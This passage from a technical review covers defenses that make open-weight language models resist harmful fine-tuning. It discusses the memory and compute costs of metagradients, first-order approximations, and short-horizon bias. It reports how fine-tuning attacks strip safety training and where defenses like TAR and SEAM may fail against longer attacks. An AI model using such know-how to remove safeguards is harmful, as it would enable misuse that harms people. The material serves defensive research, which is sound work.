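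Total memory fell by less, about 4 to 6 times, because the method does not reduce static memory. These measurements used only two steps. For the largest models, the default method's dynamic memory was 5 to 10 times its static memory. If static memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, it would be 32 times larger for a 64-step attack like TAR's. Removing nearly all of the dynamic memory would then reduce the total by only about 12% to 23%. Kemaev and colleagues suggest spreading the stored states over many devices, reversing the optimizer's updates, or checkpointing so that the number of stored states grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

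### Recreating states with REPLAY

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, stores a number of training states that grows logarithmically with the number of steps. If training is deterministic, it can recreate any other state by starting from an earlier saved one and repeating the steps in between. In a simpler scheme, saving every other state halves the storage and adds the computation of half a training run.

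REPLAY applies this idea recursively. It divides the run into a fixed number of segments, b, and saves only the state at the start of each. For a 10,000-step attack and b = 10, it works as follows:

1. Run the attack and save the states at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000.
2. Go back to step 9,000, repeat the last segment, and save every hundredth state.
3. Go back to step 9,900 and save every tenth state, then go back to step 9,990 and save every state.
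4. Backpropagate through these last steps, delete their states, and recreate the ten states that start at step 9,980.

The program continues in this way until it reaches step 0. Whenever it finishes a segment, it deletes that segment's states and divides the preceding one. Dividing 10,000 steps by ten repeatedly takes four levels, because 10⁴ = 10,000. Each level holds at most ten states at a time, so the program never stores more than about 40. Each level also repeats nearly the whole attack once.

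In general, REPLAY stores about b·log_b K states and runs the training 1 + log_b K times. (Engstrom and colleagues write k for b and T for K.) For 10,000 steps and b = 10, that is 40 states and five runs. Increasing b to 100 raises storage to 200 states but reduces the number of runs to three. Decreasing b saves storage only until about b = 3, where the program stores about 25 states. With b = 2, it stores about 27 states and needs more than 14 runs.

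The memory for stored states therefore grows very slowly with the length of the attack. With b = 10, going from 64 steps to 10,000 only about doubles it. But computation grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

The replayed run must match the original, so the program has to fix the order of the data and every other source of randomness. If the replay diverged, the backward pass would use Hessians from weights that the original run never reached, and the gradient would no longer be exact. The defender can control this randomness because the attack is the defender's own simulation.

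Trading computation for storage is an old technique, but Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to apply this version of it to metagradients through model training. Later work has adopted it, including *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to measure how each demonstration affects a robot that learns by imitation.

### Stored states for 8 billion and one trillion weights

The table below shows what these formulas imply for a defender who simulates an attacker training all of a model's weights with Adam. It counts 12 bytes per weight, 4 for the weight itself and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages, and leaves out activations, gradients and training data. (The earlier figure of 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model assumed 2 bytes per weight and no optimizer.) "Training runs" means runs of the simulated attack for each outer step.

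| Simulated steps | Method | States stored | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | One state | 1 | 96 GB | 12 TB | – |
| 64 | Store every state | 64 | 6.1 TB | 768 TB | 1 |
| 64 | REPLAY, b = 4 | 12 | 1.2 TB | 144 TB | 4 |
| 10,000 | Store every state | 10,000 | 960 TB | 120,000 TB (120 PB) | 1 |
| 10,000 | REPLAY, b = 100 | 200 | 19 TB | 2,400 TB (2.4 PB) | 3 |
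| 10,000 | REPLAY, b = 10 | 40 | 3.8 TB | 480 TB | 5 |

At 8 billion weights, a 64-step simulation is within reach of a well-equipped laboratory. A single state is too large for a GPU with 80 GB of memory, but 77 such GPUs could hold all 64 states. At a trillion weights, the stored states alone would fill 9,600 GPUs. REPLAY reduces the storage needed for the 10,000-step attack at this size from 120 petabytes to 480 terabytes, which would still fill 6,000 GPUs.

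Changing some of the assumptions could change these figures considerably. Saving the attacker's gradients, as MixFlow-MG does, adds 4 bytes per weight, which increases storage by a third. Simulating an attacker who uses plain gradient descent would reduce storage by two-thirds because there would be no running averages to store, but real attackers often use Adam. Storing the numbers at lower precision would also reduce storage, but replayed states might no longer match.

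A defender could keep saved attack states in the host computer's main memory or on disk instead of on the accelerators. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a similar system for ordinary training, which can train models with more than 100 billion weights on a single GPU. It keeps the weights, optimizer variables and accumulated gradients in main memory and sends the weights to the GPU one layer at a time.

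The burden then shifts to data transfer, which *MegaTrain* identifies as the bottleneck in its own setting. The backward pass must bring each state back to the accelerators once, even if only a few states exist at any moment. For a trillion weights and 10,000 steps, this means transferring 120 petabytes per outer step.

### A backward pass over a backward pass

Counting training runs understates the computation, because differentiating through a training step takes more operations than running it. The step includes a backward pass, and differentiating through the step requires another backward pass over it. Engstrom and colleagues say this necessarily takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic or a close variant, which is slower than the lower-precision arithmetic usually used to train large models.

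The specialized software that speeds up ordinary training also often doesn't support a backward pass over a backward pass. FlashAttention, for instance, is a fast routine for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, but Engstrom and colleagues knew of no equivalent for this operation. *GradMem* (2026), which trains language models to store a text in a small memory by gradient descent, found this to be its main computational difficulty and used custom routines to reduce it. On GPT-2, a small model by current standards, these routines cut the time from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB. Those figures are for a single inner step and texts of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Better engineering can clearly still help, but a gain of this kind is a constant factor and doesn't change how time and memory grow with the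 length of the attack.

In practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. For a small image classifier, it took 15 minutes on one GPU.

Explaining a finished model may require only a few metagradients, but a defender needs a new one, with newly computed states, at every outer step. If each outer step takes five runs of a 10,000-step simulation, the 750 outer steps that TAR used would require 37.5 million attacker steps, not counting the extra computation needed to differentiate through them.

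### The largest demonstrations

Engstrom and colleagues present REPLAY as practical for models with billions of parameters and for runs of thousands of steps. Their experiments reached both scales, but not in the same backward pass. The longest passes covered roughly 2,000 or more steps of training ResNet-9, a small image network. They also trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for 3,125 steps. In that experiment they differentiated with respect to weights on the training examples, which were introduced only at step 2,800, so the backward pass needed to cover only the last 325 steps. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the example weights were introduced 150 steps before the end of training.

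A defender has no such shortcut, because the starting weights enter at step 0.

The Gemma experiment also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so each saved state contains only these matrices and their running averages. A defender could save memory in the same way by simulating LoRA attackers, but a real attacker can train every weight.

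Ilyas and Engstrom came closer to the defender's problem because their example weights act throughout training, so the backward pass has to cover all of it. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2, and Gemma-2B with LoRA, and used the metagradient to predict how the model's losses would change if they removed some examples and retrained. For Gemma-2B, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97 when they removed a random 1% of the examples. So an exact metagradient can remain informative through a complete fine-tuning run, at least for small changes. They also found that a few hundred steps of pretraining were enough to make later training smooth, which is encouraging for defenders because fine-tuning attacks start from pretrained models.

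More recent work has not extended exact metagradients to much larger models. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) computed them for a ResNet-9 with 10 million weights and a language model with 92 million. Studying many outputs of one trained model normally requires a separate replay for each output. The paper's method is designed to reduce the number of replays, using the fact that one replay can differentiate any weighted combination of outputs. A defender can therefore differentiate a tamper-resistance loss averaged over thousands of harmful questions with a single replay. Averaging over different attacks still requires one replay per attack, because each attack passes through different states.

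In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) describe exact metagradients as feasible for "moderate-sized models and datasets". They used metagradients to learn how heavily to weight each example when training a reward model, which scores other models' answers. To limit memory and computation, they divided the training run into up to 20 segments, differentiated through one segment at a time, and updated the example weights after each. The results were much worse when segments were only a few steps long.

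They did all of this on a model with half a billion parameters, then reused the example weights to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without computing metagradients for them. The larger models improved too. This is an attractive way to save computation, but it works because the example weights belong to the data, which every model can share. A defender needs starting weights for the model itself, and those of a small model cannot simply be copied into a large one.

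*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains a language model to keep updating some of its weights as it reads a long text. As in MAML, the outer loop uses gradients of gradients to learn good starting weights for those updates, so exact metagradients of this kind are already used in language modeling. But the inner loop here is part of the model's normal operation, and its designers can choose which weights it changes and how, which a defender cannot do for a real attacker.

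## Approximations that make the method affordable

TAR does not backpropagate through the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a shift,

attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

and treat the shift as a constant when they differentiate. If the shift is constant, moving θ by a small amount moves the attacked weights by the same amount. The metagradient is then just the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights, and the defender applies it directly to the starting weights. This is the first-order approximation used in some versions of MAML. In the product formula, it replaces every factor (I − αHₜ) with the identity matrix. The backward pass through the attack disappears, so the defender no longer has to store or recreate the attacker's earlier weights.

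### How TAR works

Before simulating any attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues install an initial safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, they train the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with fixed random vectors, while it continues to predict ordinary text well. Each outer step then works as follows:

1. Sample an attack from the defender's collection, give it a fresh optimizer, and run it for 64 steps from the current weights.
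2. At about every fourth step of the attack, compute the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights, and add it to a running total.
3. Go back to the starting weights and compute the gradient of the retain loss. This loss rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its activations on that text move away from their values before this stage.
4. Update the starting weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

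Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for 750 outer steps to restrict its hazardous knowledge, using eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They used only 100 outer steps to protect the model's refusals.

An attack that lasts 64 steps passes through the end points of shorter attacks with the same data and settings, so scoring it at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on gives 16 attacks of different lengths from one run. Running those 16 separately would take 544 attacker steps instead of 64. The attacks are not independent, because they share the same path. Tamirisa and colleagues also use the same batch of held-out examples at every scoring point, which makes the total gradient less noisy.

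Tamirisa and colleagues save memory in two other ways. They move the outer optimizer's state to CPU memory before creating the attacker's optimizer. They also backpropagate the loss from each inner step immediately and keep only the accumulated gradient, which avoids storing a computation graph (the record of intermediate results that backpropagation needs) for every step at once. With small models, programmers often average the losses from several inner steps and backpropagate once, which requires keeping all the graphs until then.

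One attacker state for this model takes 96 GB by the earlier estimate. The starting weights and the accumulated gradient add 32 GB each at 4 bytes per weight. The eight GPUs have 640 GB in total, which leaves considerable room for activations. The computation is still substantial because it includes the 48,000 attacker steps and about 12,000 gradients of the tamper-resistance loss.

Tamirisa and colleagues separated the effects of the two stages in a biosecurity ablation that left out one stage at a time. With only the initial safeguard, the model scored 27.3% on hazardous questions before an attack and an average of 61.6% afterwards. With only the simulated attacks, it scored 47.3% before and 35.5% afterwards. It could score higher before the attack than after it because the tamper-resistance loss applies only once the attack has begun. With both stages, the model scored 28.1% before and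 35.2% afterwards, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 54.7%, from 67.3% without any defense.

### Choosing a loss that works along the whole attack

Henderson and colleagues used the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. For a language model, this loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Tamirisa and colleagues later compared reversed cross-entropy with a loss that rewards high entropy, meaning the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens.

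With reversed cross-entropy, the outer loop learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss then fell quickly and stayed low for the rest of the simulation. With the entropy loss, the defense eventually kept the attacker's loss high at all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss curve at a high value instead of just raising its starting point.

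An analysis by Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, suggests a partial explanation. For a classifier, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score of class i is

ŷᵢ − yᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of that class, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative grows as the prediction gets worse. A defender who maximizes cross-entropy therefore pushes hardest where the model is already failing, and the training easily diverges. If the defender instead trains the model to give all C classes equal probability, the derivative becomes ŷᵢ − 1/C, which shrinks to zero as the defender succeeds.

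Entropy is also highest when all probabilities are equal, and its gradient is zero there. In TAR, the early scoring points should therefore stop contributing to the gradient once the defense works there, leaving the gradient from later points, where the attacker has made progress. Under reversed cross-entropy, the early points would continue to dominate. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues clamped the reversed loss in their comparison, and a clamp should also stop the defender from pushing the loss past a set limit.

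SOPHON is a first-order defense designed for image models. Deng and colleagues simulate 50 attack steps with varying learning rates and batch sizes, sometimes with a new final layer, and add up the losses after every step. They alternate updates based on this total with ordinary training on the original task, for 800 iterations on three A100 GPUs.

One test used a classifier trained on ten ImageNet classes, with a defense meant to prevent its use on CIFAR-10. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the undefended model reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The defended model reached at most 15.2%, where guessing gives 10%. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. The horizon ratio was therefore at least 100 under those settings.

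The protection of an image generator looked less stable. The generator's error on the blocked task fell from 0.990 to 0.705 over 20 epochs of fine-tuning, though it was still well above the 0.479 that training from scratch achieved. It is unclear how well these results apply to language models, which are far larger and begin with much broader knowledge.

### What the first-order gradient leaves out

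For the quadratic loss from earlier, the exact metagradient after K simulated steps contains the factor (1 − αλ)^(2K), while the first-order version, which drops the Hessian product, contains only (1 − αλ)^K.

The difference is small in slow directions and large in fast ones. After 64 steps, the first-order gradient is 1.07 times the exact one where αλ = 0.001, 1.9 times where αλ = 0.01, and about 850 times where αλ = 0.1. The attacker has already removed all but about a millionth of the harmful loss in that last direction. The defender therefore puts too much effort into directions where the attack will erase the change.

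The first-order gradient also peaks at a higher αλ than the exact gradient, about 0.015 instead of 0.008. At that peak, only 14% of the harmful loss remains after the 64 steps, compared with 37% at the exact gradient's peak. So in this simple model, the approximation shifts the defense towards changes that last about half as long.

The calculation by Nichol and colleagues for small learning rates leads to a similar conclusion. The first-order approximation halves the term that makes gradients on different batches disagree, but does not remove it. In exchange, the defender avoids exploding metagradients, because there is no Hessian product to grow.

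*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a more general bound on the error. Suppose that the defender simulates K steps, the real attack takes T steps, and K is no larger than T. Let σ be the distance between the first-order gradient and the exact gradient for the real attack, divided by the size of the exact gradient. For a small learning rate α,

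σ ≤ α[M₋T + M₊G(T − K)] + O(α²)

M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The term with T − K comes from simulating too short an attack and vanishes when K = T. The term M₋T comes from dropping the Hessians and remains however long the simulation is.

In the quadratic case, the bound becomes αλ(2T − K), which matches the actual error as long as αλT is small. Lengthening the simulation from zero steps to the full length of the attack therefore only halves the error. With αλ = 0.001, a real attack of 500 steps and a simulation of 64, the bound's leading term is 0.94, and the actual error is 1.55. A small update is guaranteed to improve the defense only if σ is below 1. The gradient can still be useful when the error is above 1. In a single direction, it has the right sign but is too large,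 while across many directions it gives the wrong ones too much weight.

It is hard to tell how much this approximation weakens a real defense. Finn, Abbeel and Levine found that first-order MAML performed almost as well as the exact version in image recognition, but their models adapted for only a few steps, where theory predicts little difference. Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with adapted versions of SOPHON and of MLAC, the method of Henderson and colleagues, but MLAC differs from TAR in its loss as well as its gradient, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the approximation. A clean test would be to train the same small model twice, changing only whether the gradient includes the Hessian product.

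First-order gradients may also work for a reason that has little to do with how well they approximate exact ones. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that ordinary unlearning leaves the circuits for a harmful ability dormant. Backpropagation cannot find them in that state, so further unlearning doesn't remove them. Training an attacker reactivates them, and a gradient taken at the attacked weights can then identify which weights to change. If this hypothesis is right, the simulated attack is useful mainly for locating the ability, and the defender would lose less by ignoring the Hessians.

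### Using one attack for many updates

Even a first-order defense has to run the attack, and TAR runs a new one for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* proposes PATCHER, which runs one 300-step attack, records the total shift δ in the weights, and reuses it for the next 1,000 defense steps. At each of these steps, the defender trains the model to give safe answers at both θ and θ + δ. PATCHER repeats this cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attacker steps. Running a new attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would take 4.5 million.

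The shift gradually becomes outdated because the real attack would change as θ changes. According to the paper's analysis, reusing it for k steps adds about α²M₋M₊Kk to the relative error, which the α² factor keeps small only when reuse is short. If αM₋ and αM₊ are both 0.001, 200 steps of reuse add 0.06 to the error bound for a 300-step attack, and 1,000 steps add 0.3.

The experiments fit this pattern. After a test attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench test that succeeded was 8.8% with 200 steps of reuse, 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000. It was 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. The paper also measured the training cost of several defenses:

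| Training method | Time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Booster, one simulated step | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, attack and defense in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

The parallel version saves time by running attacks on separate GPUs while the defense continues. Its attack shifts are therefore slightly out of date even when first used, but its protection was about as good as the non-parallel version's.

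MUDMAN, the method of Sondej and colleagues, merges the two loops into one. It periodically copies the model to create an attacker. In each iteration, the attacker takes one training step, and the defender computes an unlearning gradient at the attacker's weights and applies it to the main model. Each update takes about three gradient computations, including one for retaining ordinary abilities, compared with about 80 for TAR. In early experiments, Sondej and colleagues found that alternating single steps worked better than running a separate inner loop.

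MUDMAN also scales the unlearning gradient to a fixed length, because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in training. It then discards the parts of that gradient whose sign differs from that of a running average of the gradient for ordinary text, so unlearning changes a weight only in a direction that also helps with ordinary text.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40% on models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. But they had adapted TAR to a single loop and removed its initial safeguard, so the comparison is weak evidence about TAR as published. Most of the improvement came from discarding conflicting parts of the gradient. Removing the simulated attacker made the results worse in most settings.

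### Implicit gradients and evolution strategies

Instead of dropping the Hessians, a defender could try to avoid differentiating through the individual steps. Implicit gradients, which Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues used for MAML, depend only on where the inner loop ends. With the penalty described earlier, the inner loop has to find a minimum φ* of

L(φ) + (μ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, so ∇L(φ*) + μ(φ* − θ) = 0. Differentiating that equation shows how φ* moves when θ moves, and gives the metagradient

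(I + H/μ)⁻¹ ∇L_TR(φ*)

where H is the Hessian at φ*. A program can solve for this vector with repeated Hessian-vector products at φ*, so memory does not grow with the length of the attack. Without the penalty, the condition at the minimum would simply be ∇L(φ*) = 0. The starting weights do not appear in that equation, so it contains no information about how to change them.

Real attackers have no such penalty, but stopping early has a similar effect because it keeps the weights near their starting point. For a quadratic loss, a penalty of μ = 1/(αT) roughly approximates an attack of T steps. The implicit formula then gives a factor of 1/(1 + αλT), where the true Hessian product is (1 − αλ)^T. With αλ = 0.001, both are about 0.94 after 64 steps. After 1,000 steps, the implicit factor is 0.50 and the true one is 0.37. After 10,000 steps, the implicit factor is 0.09 and the true one is 0.00005.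 A defender who relied on the implicit gradient would greatly overestimate how much the starting weights affect the result of a long attack.

Evolution strategies are black-box estimates of the kind mentioned earlier, so they need no backward pass through the attack. Let F(θ) be the tamper-resistance loss after the attack. The defender chooses a random direction u and a small distance s, runs the attack from both θ + su and θ − su, and estimates the gradient as

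u · [F(θ + su) − F(θ − su)] / 2s

averaged over many directions. The memory needed is only that of an ordinary attack, and the runs can proceed in parallel. The estimate also includes the full effect of the starting weights on the attack, which the first-order approximation ignores.

The difficulty is the number of runs. If the directions are random and the model has d weights, the squared relative error of an average over n directions is about d/n. With 8 billion weights, it would take about 8 billion pairs of attacks to reduce the error to the size of the gradient itself. Restricting the defense to 10 million trainable parameters would still require about 10 million pairs. Training can often tolerate noisier gradients, so a defender might manage with fewer, but each pair requires two complete attacks. Persistent evolution strategies shorten the wait between updates by updating partway through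 a run. They work better for a setting such as the learning rate, which acts at every step, than for starting weights, which enter only once.

### Opposing the harmful and ordinary gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a defense that works without simulating a sequence of attack steps. SEAM trains the model so that the gradient on harmful examples, g_a, points opposite to the gradient on ordinary examples, g_b. An attacker who lowers the harmful loss by descending along g_a therefore raises the ordinary loss and damages the model's general abilities. The training objective also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and raises the harmful loss so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage.

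To make the gradients oppose each other, the defender minimizes their cosine similarity, c, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Differentiating c requires Hessians because it is itself made of gradients. If ḡ_a and ḡ_b are the two gradients scaled to length 1, the exact result is

H_a(ḡ_b − cḡ_a)/‖g_a‖ + H_b(ḡ_a − cḡ_b)/‖g_b‖

Wang and colleagues estimate each product of a Hessian and a vector u by shifting the weights slightly and computing the gradient again:

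Hu ≈ [g(θ + εu) − g(θ)]/ε

The whole estimate takes four ordinary gradients. It never backpropagates through a backward pass, so it should work with fast attention software that doesn't support doing so.

The error bound grows in proportion to ε, but an ε that is too small causes rounding errors when the program subtracts two nearly equal gradients. On Llama-2-7B, ε = 0.001 worked well. Values of 0.000001, or 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the effect. With this term, training took about three times as long, which was within the range of the other defenses tested.

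A defender could use the same trick for each Hessian in an exact metagradient. This would remove the need for specialized software, but the defender would still have to recover the attacker's weights at every step.

In a test on kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training data, an attack at the highest learning rate reduced the defended model's average score on general tasks to 26.6%, compared with 48.9% for the undefended model after the same attack. The defended model's harmfulness score was zero because it no longer produced meaningful answers. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model kept its abilities, and its harmfulness score was 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the undefended model.

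SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other only at the released weights and on the defender's own examples. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing enforces the relationship after release in any defense of this kind. An attacker who changes the weights enough may reach a point where the two gradients no longer conflict. Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against some attackers who tried to preserve the model's abilities, including by mixing in ordinary data, and it withstood them. They leave stronger attacks of this type, and very large models, to future work.

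### Training a network to stand in for the attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. It takes the model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a LoRA patch, a small set of weight changes meant to make the model answer. Training alternates between two steps: the hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging patches while the defender's weights are fixed, then the defender learns to prefer safe answers even with the patch applied while the hypernetwork is fixed. The defender trains for ordinary abilities separately, without the patch.

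Generating a patch takes one pass through the hypernetwork, which Sanyal and colleagues say is orders of magnitude faster than a single step of fine-tuning. They criticize first-order approximations because the biased gradients may underestimate the threat, and they avoid this bias by making the whole process differentiable. But the gradient is exact only for the hypernetwork, which stands in for a real attacker. A real attacker can change every weight over thousands of steps, while the hypernetwork generates a separate low-rank patch for each prompt in a single pass. If the hypernetwork fails to find an effective attack, the defender isn't trained against that attack, even if the gradient is exact.

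AntiDote scales well by the standards of this field. Sanyal and colleagues used three A6000 GPUs to train ten models ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The defender trains only a LoRA patch, so the optimizer stores few variables. For a 12-billion-parameter model, AntiDote required 73.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 82.5 GB for Booster.

The defenses were tested by fine-tuning each model on data that was one-fifth harmful. For the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, 44.2% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe after ordinary safety training, 33.0% with TAR, 13.5% with Booster and 9.8% with AntiDote. AntiDote had the lowest score on nine of the ten models, but Booster was often close behind and did slightly better on the tenth. Because Booster simulates only one attack step and still did much better than TAR, which simulates 64, these results give little reason to credit AntiDote's advantage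 to a more realistic simulated attacker.

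## Short-horizon bias in other forms of meta-learning

Defenders tune models on short simulated training runs and then rely on them to withstand much longer ones. Researchers have done the same with learning rates and whole optimizers, and found that what works best over 100 steps can work badly over 10,000. This error is called short-horizon bias. A related failure occurs in adversarial training on inputs, where a model that resists a one-step attack can have almost no resistance to a ten-step attack.

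### Why short runs favor small learning rates

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that tune a learning rate by differentiating through the training it controls. The tuning can take thousands of updates, each requiring a training run, so researchers simulated runs of around 100 steps and hoped the resulting learning rates would also suit longer runs.

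To see why they might not, Wu and colleagues used a noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl that curves by different amounts in different directions, and at each step the optimizer works from a bowl of the right shape whose lowest point has moved at random. This imitates the noise from training on small batches. In a direction with curvature h, noise variance σ² and learning rate α, one step changes the average squared distance from the true minimum from A to

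(1 − αh)²A + (αh)²σ²

The first term is progress toward the minimum, and the second is noise the step adds. In steep directions, progress is fast and noise soon dominates, so lowering α reduces the loss almost at once. But lowering α also slows progress in shallow directions, where it is already slow.

A two-direction example shows the conflict. Suppose the steep direction has h = 1, σ² = 1 and initial A = 1, and the shallow direction has h = 0.01, σ² = 0 and initial A = 100. Each direction contributes ½hA to the loss, so both contributions start at 0.5.

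| Learning rate | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 550 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 1 for 500 steps, then 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

After ten steps, the low learning rate looks much better. But the best result at step 550 comes from keeping the rate high for most of the run, while the shallow direction improves, and lowering it only at the end to remove the noise. A program that chooses the rate based on results ten steps ahead would never find this schedule, because at every stage, lowering the rate immediately would give a better ten-step result.

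Wu and colleagues calculated the same effect in 1,000 dimensions. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached a loss of 4.25, while one that repeatedly minimized the loss one step ahead reached 63.86. Even the best fixed learning rate and momentum did better than the one-step schedule, at 42.19. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, minimizing the loss one step ahead is optimal.

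They then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The 100-step horizon made the learning rate decay far too quickly, with a decay exponent more than 100 times that from the 20,000-step horizon. After 20,000 training steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the schedule tuned over 100 steps than with the one tuned over 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

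Another experiment adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the rate soon became so small that progress nearly stopped. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise but caused the opposite error, with learning rates so large that training became unstable. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on details of the simulation.

Wu and colleagues said that short-horizon bias does not apply to few-shot learning, the original purpose of MAML, because the user's training run is as short as the simulated one. It can apply to a defense that reverses MAML, because the attacker decides when to stop and can train for longer than the defender simulated.

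### Gradients with the wrong sign

Short simulations can also push a setting in the wrong direction. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) demonstrated this with influence balancing, a toy task with one adjustable parameter. Over short stretches of the task, the gradient for this parameter has the wrong sign because it omits later effects that reverse the sign. Backpropagating through 1 or 10 steps at a time therefore failed to converge, while 100 steps at a time moved the parameter in the right direction.

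A stable attack cannot produce this reversal in the one-weight quadratic from earlier, because every factor in the metagradient is positive. The reversal is possible on a real loss surface, where a change to the starting weights might slow the first 64 attack steps but lead the attack toward a region where it speeds up.

Persistent evolution strategies, the method that Vicol and colleagues propose, removes the bias while still updating after every short segment of a run. It works as follows:

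1. Start many copies of the training run.
2. For each segment, give each copy its own small random change to the setting.
3. Multiply the copy's loss in that segment by the sum of all the changes it has received since the beginning, and average over the copies to estimate the gradient.
4. Update the setting, and let every copy continue from where it stopped.

The ordinary truncated version instead starts every copy in a segment from the same state, reached without random changes, and multiplies each copy's loss by only its latest change. It therefore measures the setting's effect on the loss within the current segment but misses its effect through earlier segments. When Vicol and colleagues tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000-step runs, using segments of 10 or 100 steps, the truncated version settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found a good one.

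The method helps a defender little, because the starting weights act only at step 0. To measure their effect on step 5,000, the defender still has to run 5,000 steps from the changed weights. The number of copies is also an obstacle, since Vicol and colleagues used 1,000 for a task with one parameter.

### Where longer simulations helped and where they did not

A longer horizon is not always worth the extra computation. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of small networks. Every 10 training steps, they differentiated exactly through the last 5 steps, and they compared this with differentiating exactly through the whole run.

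On three small regression datasets, with runs of 200 steps, tuning over the full horizon clearly reduced the median test error compared with the short horizon, from 10 to 7.3 on UCI Energy, from 33 to 22 on UCI Power, and from 0.053 to 0.031 on Kin8nm. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the horizon made almost no difference over 1,000 steps, with median losses of 0.434 for the short horizon and 0.436 for the full one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the simpler datasets behave more like the noisy quadratic, while on Fashion-MNIST the tuning gets stuck in local optima that are about equally good with either horizon. Full-horizon tuning also restarted training after every update and used 30 to 50 times as much computation.

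In longer runs, many rough short-horizon updates could work better than a few accurate full-horizon ones. With 4,000 steps of training on UCI Energy, Clarke and colleagues could make only 30 full-horizon updates, even with 30 times the original compute. The median error was about 6, compared with 0.34 for the version with a 5-step lookback, which made 400 updates.

This does not necessarily favor a defense like TAR, which makes hundreds of updates from 64-step simulations. The five-step windows moved forward with the training, so the program tuned the settings at every stage of the 4,000 steps. TAR's simulated attacks all start from the current defended weights and stop at step 64, so running more of them gives the defender a better estimate of those 64 steps but no information about later steps.

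The bias may not shrink steadily as the window grows. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) measured this bias in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. They tuned two learning rates on a simple choice task and compared truncated gradients with the true gradient at 25 settings. The bias generally fell with longer windows, but it varied so much between settings that a longer window may sometimes have been worse. The variance rose quickly with window length and was several orders of magnitude higher for the full-length, unbiased estimate than for the one-step estimate.

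Part of that increase is specific to reinforcement learning, where changing the settings also changes the data the program collects. A defender's harmful examples stay the same whatever the weights, so the defender avoids that source of variance but still faces the exploding metagradients described earlier. Doubling K from 64 to 128 could therefore improve or worsen the training signal, and the defender would have to test which.

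### Learned optimizers over tens of thousands of steps

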